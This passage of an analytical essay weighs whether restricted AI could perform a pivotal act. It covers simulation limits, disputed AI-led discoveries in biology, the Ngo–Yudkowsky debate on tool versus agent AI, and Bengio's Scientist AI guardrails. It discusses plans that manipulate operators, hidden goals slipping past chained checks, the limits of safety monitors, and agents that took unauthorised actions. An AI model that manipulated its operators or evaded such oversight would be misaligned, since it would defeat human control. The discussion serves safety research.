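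Yudkowsky could reply that he said only that the hypothesis would come up, and that a restricted AI would have millions of papers to work from. That seems fair, and it makes the apple a poor guide to what such an AI could do. It matters more whether existing papers contain the measurements that distinguish a working nanosystem from one that jams. They contain many for machines made of protein, because biologists have studied proteins intensively. They contain far fewer for machines made of diamond-like materials, which Yudkowsky has often used as an example, because hardly anybody has tried to build them and recorded how they fail. In another essay, titotal reviewed attempts to build such materials by placing atoms one at a time and concluded that researchers were very far from doing it.

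### What simulation can supply

Missing measurements would matter less if an AI could compute them. AlphaZero could learn chess entirely from self-play because a computer can apply the rules exactly. AlphaFold's developers added its more confident predictions for about 350,000 sequences to its training data, which made it more accurate. This is a partial exception to Yudkowsky's point about samples, though it worked because the model had already learned from measured structures.

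Atoms follow the rules of quantum mechanics, which people know very well but find difficult to apply to many particles at once. In an ordinary simulation, each particle has one position and one velocity, so twice as many particles require twice as many numbers. Quantum particles can influence each other so that no particle has a complete description of its own. An exact simulation must then store a number for every combination of states that the particles could be in together.

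If each particle has only two possible states, two particles have four combinations, three have eight, and n particles have 2ⁿ. The table is based on an assumed 16 bytes per number.

| Particles | Numbers to store | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 17 gigabytes |
| 50 | about 1 quadrillion | 18 petabytes |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | more bytes than there are atoms in the observable universe |

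A computer with a million times as much memory could handle only 20 more particles. A more intelligent system couldn't shrink the full table, but it might find ways to avoid computing it. Quantum computers could in principle avoid storing the table too, since their parts obey the same rules as the particles, but people would first have to build large and reliable enough ones.

Chemists avoid the table by approximating. The most widely used method, density functional theory, tracks how densely electrons fill each region instead of tracking every combination. With standard versions, doubling the number of atoms takes about eight times as much work, which is practical for hundreds of atoms. In a third essay, on computational materials science, titotal used the method to show how approximations can reduce accuracy. It can be quite bad at predicting band gaps, the energy electrons need before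 a material will conduct. For silicon, the most thoroughly studied semiconductor, a standard version gives a gap of about 0.6 electronvolts, but the measured value is about 1.1. Other versions do better for silicon, but people know which ones to trust because somebody has measured the gap. One of the more accurate alternatives to density functional theory takes about 128 times as much work each time the number of atoms doubles.

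The speed of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier it must cross, so a small error in the calculated barrier can cause a large error in the predicted speed. Chemists consider a calculation very accurate if its error is only 1 kilocalorie per mole, but at room temperature that error makes the predicted speed wrong by a factor of about 5. An error of 5 kilocalories per mole makes it wrong by a factor of about 4,600, so a harmful reaction that a designer expects about once an hour might happen about once a second.

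Suppose a machine copies itself by placing a million atoms, and its designer calculates that each placement has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. About 37% of the copies should then be perfect. If the designer has overestimated the energy barrier against a wrong placement by just 1 kilocalorie per mole, the real failure rate is about five times as high, and fewer than 1% of copies are perfect.

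A larger search in an imperfect simulator can also select results with larger errors. Suppose an AI evaluates 1,000 equally strong designs, and the simulator's estimates of their strength have random errors of typically 10%. The top-ranked design will look about 32% stronger than it is, or almost 50% stronger if the AI evaluates a million designs. The effect is usually milder in practice because real designs differ in quality, but an AI with no real test results has no independent way to tell which of the simulator's estimates are wrong.

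There are good replies to this pessimism. Engineers don't need to simulate every atom in a bridge, because they make it several times stronger than necessary. K. Eric Drexler, whose book *Nanosystems* is the best-known account of how such machines might work, argued that designers can choose stiff structures whose behaviour is easy to predict and leave wide margins for error. An AI needs only one design that works, so it can avoid designs that depend on difficult calculations. AlphaFold also showed that some calculations that had seemed necessary aren't, since it predicts a protein's shape without simulating the folding.

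These replies establish that exact simulation isn't necessary, which titotal's essays don't really dispute, but not that approximate simulation is enough. A designer has to know roughly how large the errors are before choosing a margin, and for a new kind of machine that knowledge normally comes from tests. Still, "hard limits" may overstate what titotal found. Exact simulation has a hard limit, but the limit on useful design depends on how predictable the best available designs are, which nobody knows for nanosystems.

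### What AI has found in existing data

The clearest recent example of second-rung science is disputed. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had found an unknown molecular system in viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, was also first noticed as a strange pattern of repeats in DNA.

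Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The data covered 1.9 billion groups of related proteins, according to Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. About 950 agents worked on the task for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked out 20 to examine more closely, work that would have taken an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Beside one of these genes, an agent found a row of repeated DNA segments, each about 200 letters long, and a second gene for a protein of unknown function. Anthropic named the whole arrangement ART. Scientists already knew of the enzyme itself, according to NDTV's *Anthropic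 Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*.

Laboratory work began only after the discovery, and the first follow-up evidence came from old data. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which other researchers recorded the RNA produced while a virus infected bacteria. They weren't studying ART, but their records showed that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNAs again.

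Nobody has shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs, or what the system does for the virus. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the system might be a new gene-editing mechanism. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, calls the results very interesting but preliminary, and says they don't demonstrate gene editing. Further analysis of the same sequences might suggest a function, but confirming it will require experiments.

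A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had shared its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript on the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. He says his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year earlier, from the same 2022 data that Claude supposedly found for itself. Anthropic replied that it didn't know of any earlier publication describing ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to those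 conversations.

Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence for independent discovery. The agents' transcripts show Claude examining the DNA and recognising the unusual repeats, and the researchers link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes simple copying less likely, but the evidence comes from the company itself and can't rule out that something in training made the model more likely to look there.

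On either account, somebody reached a new finding from existing data without a new experiment, which supports the claim that archives contain unnoticed discoveries. The accounts differ much more on how capable the AI was. If Mestre is right that the findings are essentially the same, a small human group could also reach this one, given more time. The finding would then fall well short of the concepts beyond present human knowledge that Yudkowsky expected nanosystems to need.

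The search does sound fairly close to a system he imagined in 2021, though, when Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether science could be shallow. That system would think 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. Here, hundreds of agents looked for odd patterns, of which a row of repeats is one of the simplest. He couldn't absolutely rule out that people would get correct science papers from shallow methods within five years, but it would have surprised him. Those five years have now passed. As with the mathematical results, however, a general-purpose model did the work, so we don't know whether a truly shallow system could have done it.

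A smaller case suggests that the second and third rungs may be hard to keep apart. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes how Claude analysed measurement files from a chemistry laboratory. Claude put a sample's purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. It finished its report in 25 minutes, while the laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement. Claude also proposed a test to confirm the result, which the chemists had run three days earlier. These are Anthropic's own claims about one sample. Even so, it isn't surprising that an AI that can explain data can also tell which measurement is missing. The builders could forbid it to request experiments, but it would probably still have that ability.

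### Designs that people had to test

On the top rung, the best recent evidence comes from biology, where an AI can write a design as a sequence and a laboratory can make it. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used a genome language model, which learns from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They had to make and test about 300 designs in the laboratory to find the 16 that worked.

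Enzymes designed to speed up a particular reaction have had a similar success rate. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Enzymes* describes a team that used an AI model called PLACER to predict details of each enzyme's structure, and discarded designs in which an important chemical bond didn't form consistently. This extra computation quadrupled the success rate to 5.2%, which still left about 18 failures for every success.

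Designing binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, has gone better. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets with very little human help beyond the initial prompt, and two outside companies made and tested them. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* gives success rates of 26.7% and 22.6% when the models handled all the targets in one session, and 35.1% when they handled each target separately. The typical rate is 10 to 15%. For most targets, the models also did better than the human entrants in design contests. This comparison is somewhat weakened because the models had access to the entries in four of the six contests, though their instructions restricted how they could use them.

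Results varied widely around the average, from no working designs for some targets to as many as 90% for others. Anthropic also chose mostly targets that scientists had already studied extensively. That was sensible because it allowed comparison with published results, but a pivotal invention would probably need parts for which there is less data.

Success rates also matter more for machines than for single molecules. Suppose a nanosystem needs ten newly designed parts, each with an independent 35.1% chance of working. If nobody tests the parts before assembly, the whole machine works about once in 35,000 attempts. If people can test each part separately and request a new design after each failure, they need about 28 tests on average. For an even chance of success without testing, each of the ten parts would need a 93% chance of working. In a machine with 1,000 parts, each would need a 99.93%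 chance.

Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested the binders, argues that AI will ultimately have to interact with the physical world, and that it should send designs to automated laboratories and learn from the results. The company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells such tests, but the arithmetic supports some version of the idea. People could keep the AI away from the laboratory, run the 28 tests for it, and tell it only which designs had failed, which takes one bit per test. This removes most of the difficulty with individual parts, provided that some design for every part has a reasonable chance of working. It helps less with a machine that copies itself, because parts that work separately can still fail together, and people can't test the complete machine without building the thing they were worried about.

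## Whether a system that only answers is less of an agent

A theorem prover, an analyst of old data and a protein designer all return answers, and people decide what to do with them. Many hope that such a system would be less dangerous than one that pursues goals in the world, even if it were much smarter than any human. In September 2021, Yudkowsky gave Ngo two reasons to doubt this. He argued that an AI that produces a plan that can save the world must have selected that plan for its consequences, whoever carries it out. He also argued that training that makes an AI good enough at hard science will probably make it good at many other things, including taking control.

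### Plans selected for their consequences

Yudkowsky illustrates this kind of selection with the outcome pump, an imaginary device from his 2007 essay. It contains a time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens, and it does this without a mind or any planning. Suppose you set it to make a fair coin land heads twenty times in a row. It will reset time about a million times, but you will remember only the last attempt, in which you get twenty heads.

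The pump is still dangerous. In the essay, someone's mother is trapped in a burning building, and they ask the pump to get her far away from the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, which satisfies the request as well as a rescue would.

Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" to mean finding outputs by their predicted consequences. Readers confuse this with the moral theory of the same name, so "search over outcomes" is a clearer term. Such a search can be modest. In a 1970 experiment, chimpanzees learned to pick the key to the first of five boxes, where each box held the key to the next and the last held food. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a strong enough search is dangerous whatever process carries it out, because the dangerous plans would work.

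Ngo described a hypothetical planner that takes any situation and goal and explains how to get from one to the other, even for situations that nobody is in. For example, you could ask it how a general might have won a 17th-century siege. The planner would need to reason about consequences, but Ngo thought it would still differ from an agent, which also uses that reasoning to choose its own actions. Soares said that the planner describes plans that would work if somebody executed them, while the frightening system executes them itself.

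Yudkowsky granted that this is a real difference and that such a planner would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He had three worries. Training might not produce a system that cares only about hypothetical situations, just as natural selection for having offspring didn't produce animals that think about having offspring. A plan that kills or manipulates the operators in an imagined situation might do the same to the real operators who read it. And the planner becomes the dangerous agent, without any change inside it, if somebody gives it a description of the actual world and connects its output to something that can act, which he said would take only one line of code.

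Even careful operators would have to write that line at some point, because a plan for an imaginary world doesn't stop a real AI project. Anyone who wants a pivotal act has to describe the real situation and have somebody follow the plan. The operators can still read the plan before they act, which is an advantage if they can understand it.

In his notes on the conversation, Soares explained why he thinks a powerful plan is frightening no matter where it comes from. His example was a set of instructions that would let almost anybody get rich by founding a company, whatever their competitors did. The instructions would have to include ways of noticing and correcting problems, perhaps even superhuman methods for finding competitors' psychological weak points. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, couldn't have written such instructions because the steps it suggested would have interfered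 with each other.

Soares compared a good plan to a laser, in which all the light travels in step. If one part of a plan trades five oranges for two apples and another part trades the two apples for four oranges, the plan has wasted an orange. A plan that never wastes resources in this way behaves as if it served a single consistent preference. Mathematicians have proved several theorems showing this, but none determines what the preference is. A plan that corrects for every obstacle might also correct for people who try to stop it. Soares said that people are therefore asking for a very unnatural kind of plan, one that overcomes every obstacle except its own operators.

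Yudkowsky didn't think that limiting the AI to short plans would help, because the danger comes from how hard it must work to find them. Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on how to manipulate the people who will carry out the solution. Yudkowsky thought that 1% would be lethal, and that the fraction must be so small that the AI never finishes a thought about killing its operators. If an act took the equivalent of thirty years of research, 1% would give the AI nearly four months to think about manipulation.

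This argument establishes that a powerful plan is dangerous if it aims at slightly the wrong target, but not that a system which only describes plans will aim at the wrong target. Most mistakes in a complicated plan just make it fail. In the burning building example, the request itself leaves something out, so a stronger search makes things worse. The danger therefore depends a lot on how completely people can state what they want, and they probably can't do that for a nanosystem released outdoors.

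### Abilities that carry over

An AI that never produced a plan might still learn how to make one. Yudkowsky calls cognition shallow when it relies on a huge number of memorised local patterns, and deep when it uses general patterns that also work in unfamiliar domains. A child would have to memorise 10,000 sums to add any two numbers below 100 from memory, and would still be unable to add 100 and 1. A child who understands how to carry digits can add numbers of any length.

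Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was mostly shallow. One test for shallowness is to give a system an example slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. He wanted to say that a shallow system might learn to multiply 27 by 18 but not to find the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle, but he admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had shown these two abilities to be very close together.

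He compared closely related abilities to driving cars of different colours. A system trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, because nearly everything about driving them is the same. It may never drive a blue car, and you could perhaps train it to refuse, but leaving blue cars out of its training won't make it unable to drive them. In his view, an AI that learns to do sufficiently hard science is similarly close to one that can take over the world.

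The comparison makes the claim easy to understand but isn't evidence for it, since the dispute is about whether science and seizing power have that much in common. Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly about humans, who design cars with the same brains that made handaxes and have no brain region specialized for designing cars. He also mentioned his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. GPT-3 later turned out to be more general than even Yudkowsky had argued.

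He also gave a reason why training should find general abilities. A difficult problem contains many smaller problems, and training is likely to find one set of patterns that helps with all of them before it finds a separate solution to each. He thought that people with enough understanding could build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, but he expected them to build a general driver first. He listed a narrow nanoengineer, made of countless shallow patterns and lacking any model of the big picture containing humans, among the more plausible lucky surprises, though he didn't expect it to happen.

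The level of ability also matters. Yudkowsky usually regards the gap between a dull person and Einstein as tiny compared with the range of possible minds, but here he thought it was important. He thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics probably wouldn't destroy the world if it reached the level of a dull person, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. His example was John von Neumann, who did great work in mathematics and physics but also had political opinions and helped to develop the theory of utility, which describes how a consistent agent chooses. He is only one example, though, and many excellent mathematicians have been bad at politics.

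### Ngo's case for separation

Ngo hoped that an AI could have great understanding and little agency, partly because training strengthens whatever earns reward. An AI that mainly answers questions and makes predictions gains little from long-term goals, memory of what it was doing last month, or knowing that it is an AI in training. Nearly every organism has some form of self-model, but he thought one would be very hard for an AI to acquire without strong pressure in that direction. He also thought that science might require only a little ability to cause things in the world, and that training data could keep that ability limited.

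Yudkowsky replied that even if an AI does not need a model of itself to do science, its builders may still have made something so close to modelling itself that it starts doing so by accident, especially if this is even slightly useful. He also doubted that a small amount of an ability is much easier to get than a large amount, because the underlying machinery is the same.

Ngo had a different explanation of why humans want power. Our ancestors evolved in bodies that had to survive all day in a harsh environment, and in groups that rewarded people for taking control. Emotions and other reward signals drive us to pursue goals, and he thought we would be much safer without them but not much worse at recognising patterns. Evolution did very little to make brains good at science, so it should be considerably easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good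 at taking over the world.

Part of Ngo's explanation was what he called the genomic bottleneck. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and a brain has about 100 trillion connections, so parents can't pass on most of what they know through their genes. Each child has to learn it again. Ngo thought this had pushed evolution towards people who can pursue new goals in every generation. The same pressure doesn't apply to an AI, because training adjusts its connections directly and its developers can copy the result. Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck had made humans more agentic.

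Ngo suggested measuring the risk by asking how much extra reward an AI that designs nanosystems would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. If it would get very little, training shouldn't produce an expert on humans. Yudkowsky answered that humans didn't evolve to build nuclear power stations either, but gained that ability as a by-product of others that evolution did select for. Ngo thought this happened only because of the bottleneck, and they didn't take the matter further.

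Ngo pointed out that a cat's visual cortex does something impressive without obviously searching for anything, and he asked why a planner couldn't choose plans the way the cortex recognises objects. Yudkowsky agreed about the cortex but said it was no coincidence that no animal is only a visual cortex. The whole cat does search, for movements that will catch a mouse. If some pivotal act needed only pattern recognition, he would have been as interested in that as in theorem proving, which he treated as an exception for similar reasons.

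In a later conversation, Ngo objected that Yudkowsky was trusting one big abstraction too much, as he had in his debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky had emphasised AIs that improve their own designs in that debate, but AI then became far more capable mostly because people used more computing power and data. Yudkowsky accepted that he should have paid more attention to that possibility, but said that his argument had been about a later stage and was still right about it. He also thought that AI would probably bring a surprise somewhere, but that one shouldn't count on it happening exactly where it would help.

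Ngo and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. Ngo's points about evolution are good reasons to think that an AI trained to answer questions wouldn't want power, but weaker reasons to think that it couldn't get power if somebody gave it a goal or if further training accidentally gave it one. The comparison with cars is about what a system could easily start doing, so it could be right even about an AI with no ambition. A careful group that used such an AI briefly and didn't train it further might still be fairly safe.

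### The older dispute about tools

People had much the same argument in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting what he called tool AI. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result, along with other options, and leaves the decision to the user. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which has no goal that it could advance by tricking users into taking a particular road.

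Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps works well because people have already settled what makes a route good, and because anyone can understand a route. A plan to cure a disease might have a million effects. If the user can review only a hundred of them, the tool must leave out 99.99%, and its choice of which effects to show has to reflect what people care about. He didn't rule out building a system that only gives plans, but he thought making it safe would take the same kind of expertise as making a safe agent.

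In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen added that competition will lead companies to prefer agents, because a tool has to wait for a human at every step. Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can choose what data to look at, which experiments to run and what to calculate next. For example, a system that has to find a whole number from 1 to 1,000 by learning whether it is above various thresholds needs at most ten answers if it chooses the thresholds itself, but about 1,500 on average if somebody else picks them at random.

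A system that only has to perform one pivotal act doesn't need to succeed in the market, so the commercial half of Branwen's argument matters less here than the half about learning. If agents learn hard science much faster than tools do, somebody will probably build a dangerous agent before anybody has a tool good enough to stop them.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the strongest current case for separating understanding from agency. They propose a system called Scientist AI that explains the world but has no preferences about it. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. In their design, they keep the intelligence, restrict the system's actions to calculating probabilities, and aim to eliminate its goals.

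They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another when nothing in the evidence requires that preference. A program that learns from data to tell cats from dogs has no goal in this sense. If its designers make it count each mistake about a dog twice, it does have a goal, though a harmless one.

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model produces theories about what caused the observations and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine then uses all the theories to answer questions. If a theory with a 70% probability implies that a drug has a 90% chance of working, and a rival theory with a 30% probability implies a 20% chance, the answer is 69%. For a given world model and question there is only one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next.

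The design treats what people say as evidence to explain. If a company claims that its drug works, the system learns that the company made the claim, and whether the drug works is a separate question. It can therefore learn about liars without imitating them. Unlike a science-only system, it learns a great deal about people, and the design relies on the system's lack of goals to keep that knowledge harmless.

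Bengio and his co-authors expect Scientist AI to have three main uses. It could help scientists, for example by proposing experiments whose results competing theories predict differently. It could serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm from each action another AI proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. It could also help researchers build superintelligence more safely, although they would then have to judge research that they couldn't have produced themselves.

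Scientist AI's designers acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers. This is nearly the same as Yudkowsky's point about the hypothetical planner. They propose that another copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers for danger. They say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as whatever it guards, and that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

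In 2021, Yudkowsky also replied briefly to the idea of performing a pivotal act purely by predicting text. He argued that if the text describes deep reasoning by agents, a system that predicts it well must be able to do that reasoning. For example, a program that could predict a chess champion's moves could also play like a champion. The argument applies to Scientist AI to some extent, because Bengio wants it to predict what deceptive agents will do.

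The search over outcomes may also just move elsewhere. Scientist AI outputs probabilities, so people would need other software to propose plans for it to assess. If that software proposes a million plans and keeps the one most likely to succeed, it has selected about as strongly as the outcome pump did to get twenty heads. This still seems better than a search hidden inside a neural network, because people write the selection rule and can read it. But they could leave something out of the rule, as the person at the burning building did.

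### What LawZero has published since

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop these ideas. LawZero has since published a non-technical overview of Scientist AI, and its researchers have discussed whether a model could detect that it is in training from the random noise that developers add to neural networks. Its most relevant publication is a formal safety argument, which it announced in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*.

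Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They require that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor trains on a fixed set of data. If one of its forecasts later changes the world, developers may record the result as data for a future training run, but they can't use it to adjust or choose the current predictor. The predictor can therefore learn to forecast the effects of its own answers without learning to prefer some effects over others.

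The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A serious plot needs the predictor to underestimate danger many times, in a coordinated way, or else by a very large amount.
2. Predictors that do this are extremely rare, even among those that score equally well in training.
3. Training has no direct reason to favour them, because it never rewards what they would achieve.

Under the theorem, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of training score, before training has favoured any of them, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

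The paper proves the inequality but only argues that R and C are small. Yudkowsky's argument about learning would apply to the claim that they are small. Suppose a plot has to get past 20 checks and the predictor wrongly approves 10% of dangerous actions. If the errors are independent, the plot succeeds about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If a single hidden goal causes all of the errors, the plot could succeed every time. The paper answers that such a goal would either show up in the predictor's explanations or require a pattern of errors that there is no reason to expect from training. This is plausible, but it depends on how neural networks learn, and nobody can yet calculate C for a real one.

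The paper's scope also leaves out much of what a pivotal act would need. It excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact. Too little data is one of the main problems for a new nanosystem. The paper gives requirements for the program that would separate claims from facts, but no finished algorithm.

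Another complication is that the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. Suppose the harm is a catastrophe from any AI, rival projects already make its probability 20%, and the guardrail allows the odds to double. It could then approve an answer that raises the probability to 33%. The operators could choose a stricter limit, but silence isn't safe during the acute risk period, and a guardrail that blocked every risky answer would also block most pivotal acts.

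*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) raises a more general difficulty by proving that any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe must mislabel at least one. That agent runs the program on itself, then makes a dangerous request if the program labels it safe and a harmless one if the program labels it unsafe.

This rules out a perfect judge of agents, but a guardrail could still be very useful. It can wait until an agent proposes a particular action and judge only that action, when it is too late for the agent to do the opposite. It can also refuse to answer. The difficulty returns if the action is to run another complicated program. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. It treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

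Even a perfect guardrail would protect people only from the AIs connected to it. The acute risk period would end only if every developer who could build a dangerous AI used one, and some wouldn't want to. Scientist AI might help persuade governments to require this, but only if they believed its forecasts were honest. A forecast of disaster that they trusted could be more convincing than a warning from someone with an interest in the matter.

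### What language models have shown

Language models have become much better at science than Yudkowsky expected in 2021. In one of the later conversations, Ngo argued that a dull person and Einstein have almost the same kind of brain, so if AI without general intelligence could surpass the dull person at research, it would be strange for it to get stuck before reaching Einstein. Yudkowsky tentatively answered that it would probably get stuck below the dull person. He thought GPT-3 couldn't have invented a handaxe, and he suspected that scaling up the same kind of model wouldn't be enough to produce general AI.

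Five years later, language models have proved hundreds of new theorems and noticed a previously unknown arrangement of genes. In early 2026, one also found a simple formula for some complicated expressions in theoretical physics. Anthropic (2026) said this kind of problem suits language models best because it involves spotting structure in symbols, and noted that humans had identified the problem. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that chooses research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. One of the system's papers passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

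Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very impressed by the workshop paper. He told Ngo in 2021 that many published papers only rearrange scientific-sounding sentences, and recalled that years earlier a program written by three MIT students had fooled academic publishers with nonsense. The theorems are much better evidence, because how a proof sounds doesn't affect whether a checker accepts it.

These results count against his guess about where the methods would get stuck. They are weaker evidence on whether scientific skill brings agency with it. Developers first train a leading model to predict text, much of it written by people pursuing goals, and then reward it for completing tasks, which increasingly means writing software and using computers for hours. Yudkowsky's argument predicts a model that is good at both science and acting, but anyone would expect the same from training on both. Some of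 these agents have also taken actions that nobody authorised, which is alarming but doesn't show what a system trained only to answer would do.

A small piece of evidence favours Yudkowsky. In 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, with less than 2% of the computing power used for the original training. A pure predictor was therefore quite close to a useful assistant. But an assistant that writes a summary on request is still a long way from a system that can take over the world. The predictor may also have been close to an assistant because its training text contained so many examples of people helping each other, rather than because it understood science.

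A better test would compare two systems of equal scientific skill, one trained only to explain and predict and the other also trained to act. Researchers could measure how much extra training the first needed to act as competently as the second. If it needed very little, learning science would already teach most of what agency requires. If it needed nearly as much as an untrained system, Ngo would be mostly right. Nobody can run this test yet, because nobody has built a system that has the leading models' scientific skill without their training to act.

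## How much thinking a pivotal act might take

A restricted system could have every ability that an act requires and still be too slow. Deliberation time measures a system's thinking by how long a human researcher would need to do the same thinking. If an AI thinks faster than people do, it can fit years of deliberation into weeks, and its developers can run many copies at once. Neither the speed nor the copies help when the next step has to wait for something to happen in the world.

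### Copies, speed and waiting

Suppose an act requires W researcher-years of thinking. A share s of this thinking is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the step before. The developers can divide the rest among p copies of the AI, each thinking v times as fast as a human, and the experiments take E years. Then:

wall-clock time = W(s + (1 − s)/p)/v + E

Suppose, as an invented example, that W is 10,000 researcher-years, of which 1% is serial, and that 10,000 copies think at 50 times human speed. The serial steps take 100 years of thought, and each copy's share of the rest takes another 0.99 years. At 50 times human speed, that is about 2.0 years, the upper end of Yudkowsky's guess of three months to two years for the window. Doubling the number of copies would save less than four days, while doubling their speed would save a year. If the act also needs three years of experiments,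 the total is 5 years, and even infinitely fast thinking would only reduce it to 3.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about machines with many processors in 1967. With enough copies, serial steps take up nearly all the remaining time, so the answer depends heavily on how much of the work is serial, which nobody knows. The table keeps W and p at 10,000 and leaves out experiments.

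| Serial share | 5 times human speed | 50 times | 500 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2 years | 80 days | 8 days |
| 1% | 20 years | 2.0 years | 74 days |
| 10% | 200 years | 20 years | 2.0 years |

Developers with a fixed number of chips would rather have a few fast copies than many slow ones. For example, 100 copies at 5,000 times human speed do as much thinking per year as 10,000 copies at 50 times, but they would finish the illustrative job in about two weeks. However, developers can't freely trade copies for speed. A language model writes text one piece at a time, and extra chips speed up a single stream of text only to a point, while many separate streams can share the same chips efficiently.

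The formula is crude in other ways. It assumes that the AI does nothing useful while an experiment runs, which is too pessimistic if the AI can work on something else. It also leaves out the time that copies of the AI spend reading each other's work, though Yudkowsky expected this to be a smaller problem for AIs than for people. In a discussion with Ngo about why AI might improve faster than humans did, he pointed out that human brains "don't scale and mesh", while people could plausibly run more and more of an AI. He compared the advantage to communication between humans, but squared.

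### How large the job might be

The best-known discussions of pivotal acts don't estimate W, and perhaps nobody has. Yudkowsky came closest when Ngo asked how much better algorithms could become on existing hardware. He said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually run general AI on a home computer from 1995, but he didn't know whether getting fairly close would take a hundred years or a thousand. His guess concerned a different task, and a whole civilisation rather than one team. But if someone who has thought about the subject for decades can't get within a factor of ten, a precise figure for W probably isn't available.

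In his earlier conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky also imagined a "Textbook From 100 Years In The Future" containing simple, robust methods for building AI that work. Anyone who had the book could deliberately build almost any kind of mind. The hundred years are a figure of speech, since he was using the textbook to separate what is possible in principle from what people will manage on their first attempt. But if they stood for a century of discoveries that had to come in order, an AI would have to think 400 times as fast as people to write the book in three months.

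Past research gives some idea of scale, although converting head counts into researcher-years takes guesswork. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about eight years, including a year repairing a gap in the proof with Richard Taylor's help. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups between the mid-1950s and the early 1980s. If each spent ten years on it, the total is 1,000 researcher-years. The Los Alamos laboratory took about 27 months from its opening in 1943 to the first nuclear test. If an average of 1,500 people did technical work there, the total is roughly 3,400 researcher-years.

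These efforts also limit how long the serial part can have been, because people thinking at normal speed completed it within the calendar time.

| Effort | Researcher-years | Calendar time | Longest possible chain at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | about 8 | 8 years | 2 months |
| Finite simple groups | roughly 1,000 | about 30 years | 7 months |
| Los Alamos | roughly 3,400 | 27 months | 16 days |

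By this measure, an AI thinking at 50 times human speed could fit a project the size of any of these into the two-year window. The illustrative figure of 100 years of serial thought looks rather pessimistic by comparison. But people finished these projects, and people usually start a project only when the necessary ideas are within reach. More than two centuries passed between Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's, and no laboratory could have planned when the ideas in between would arrive. If a pivotal act needs concepts that no human has yet, the serial thought it requires may be closer in length to those centuries than to the work at Los Alamos.

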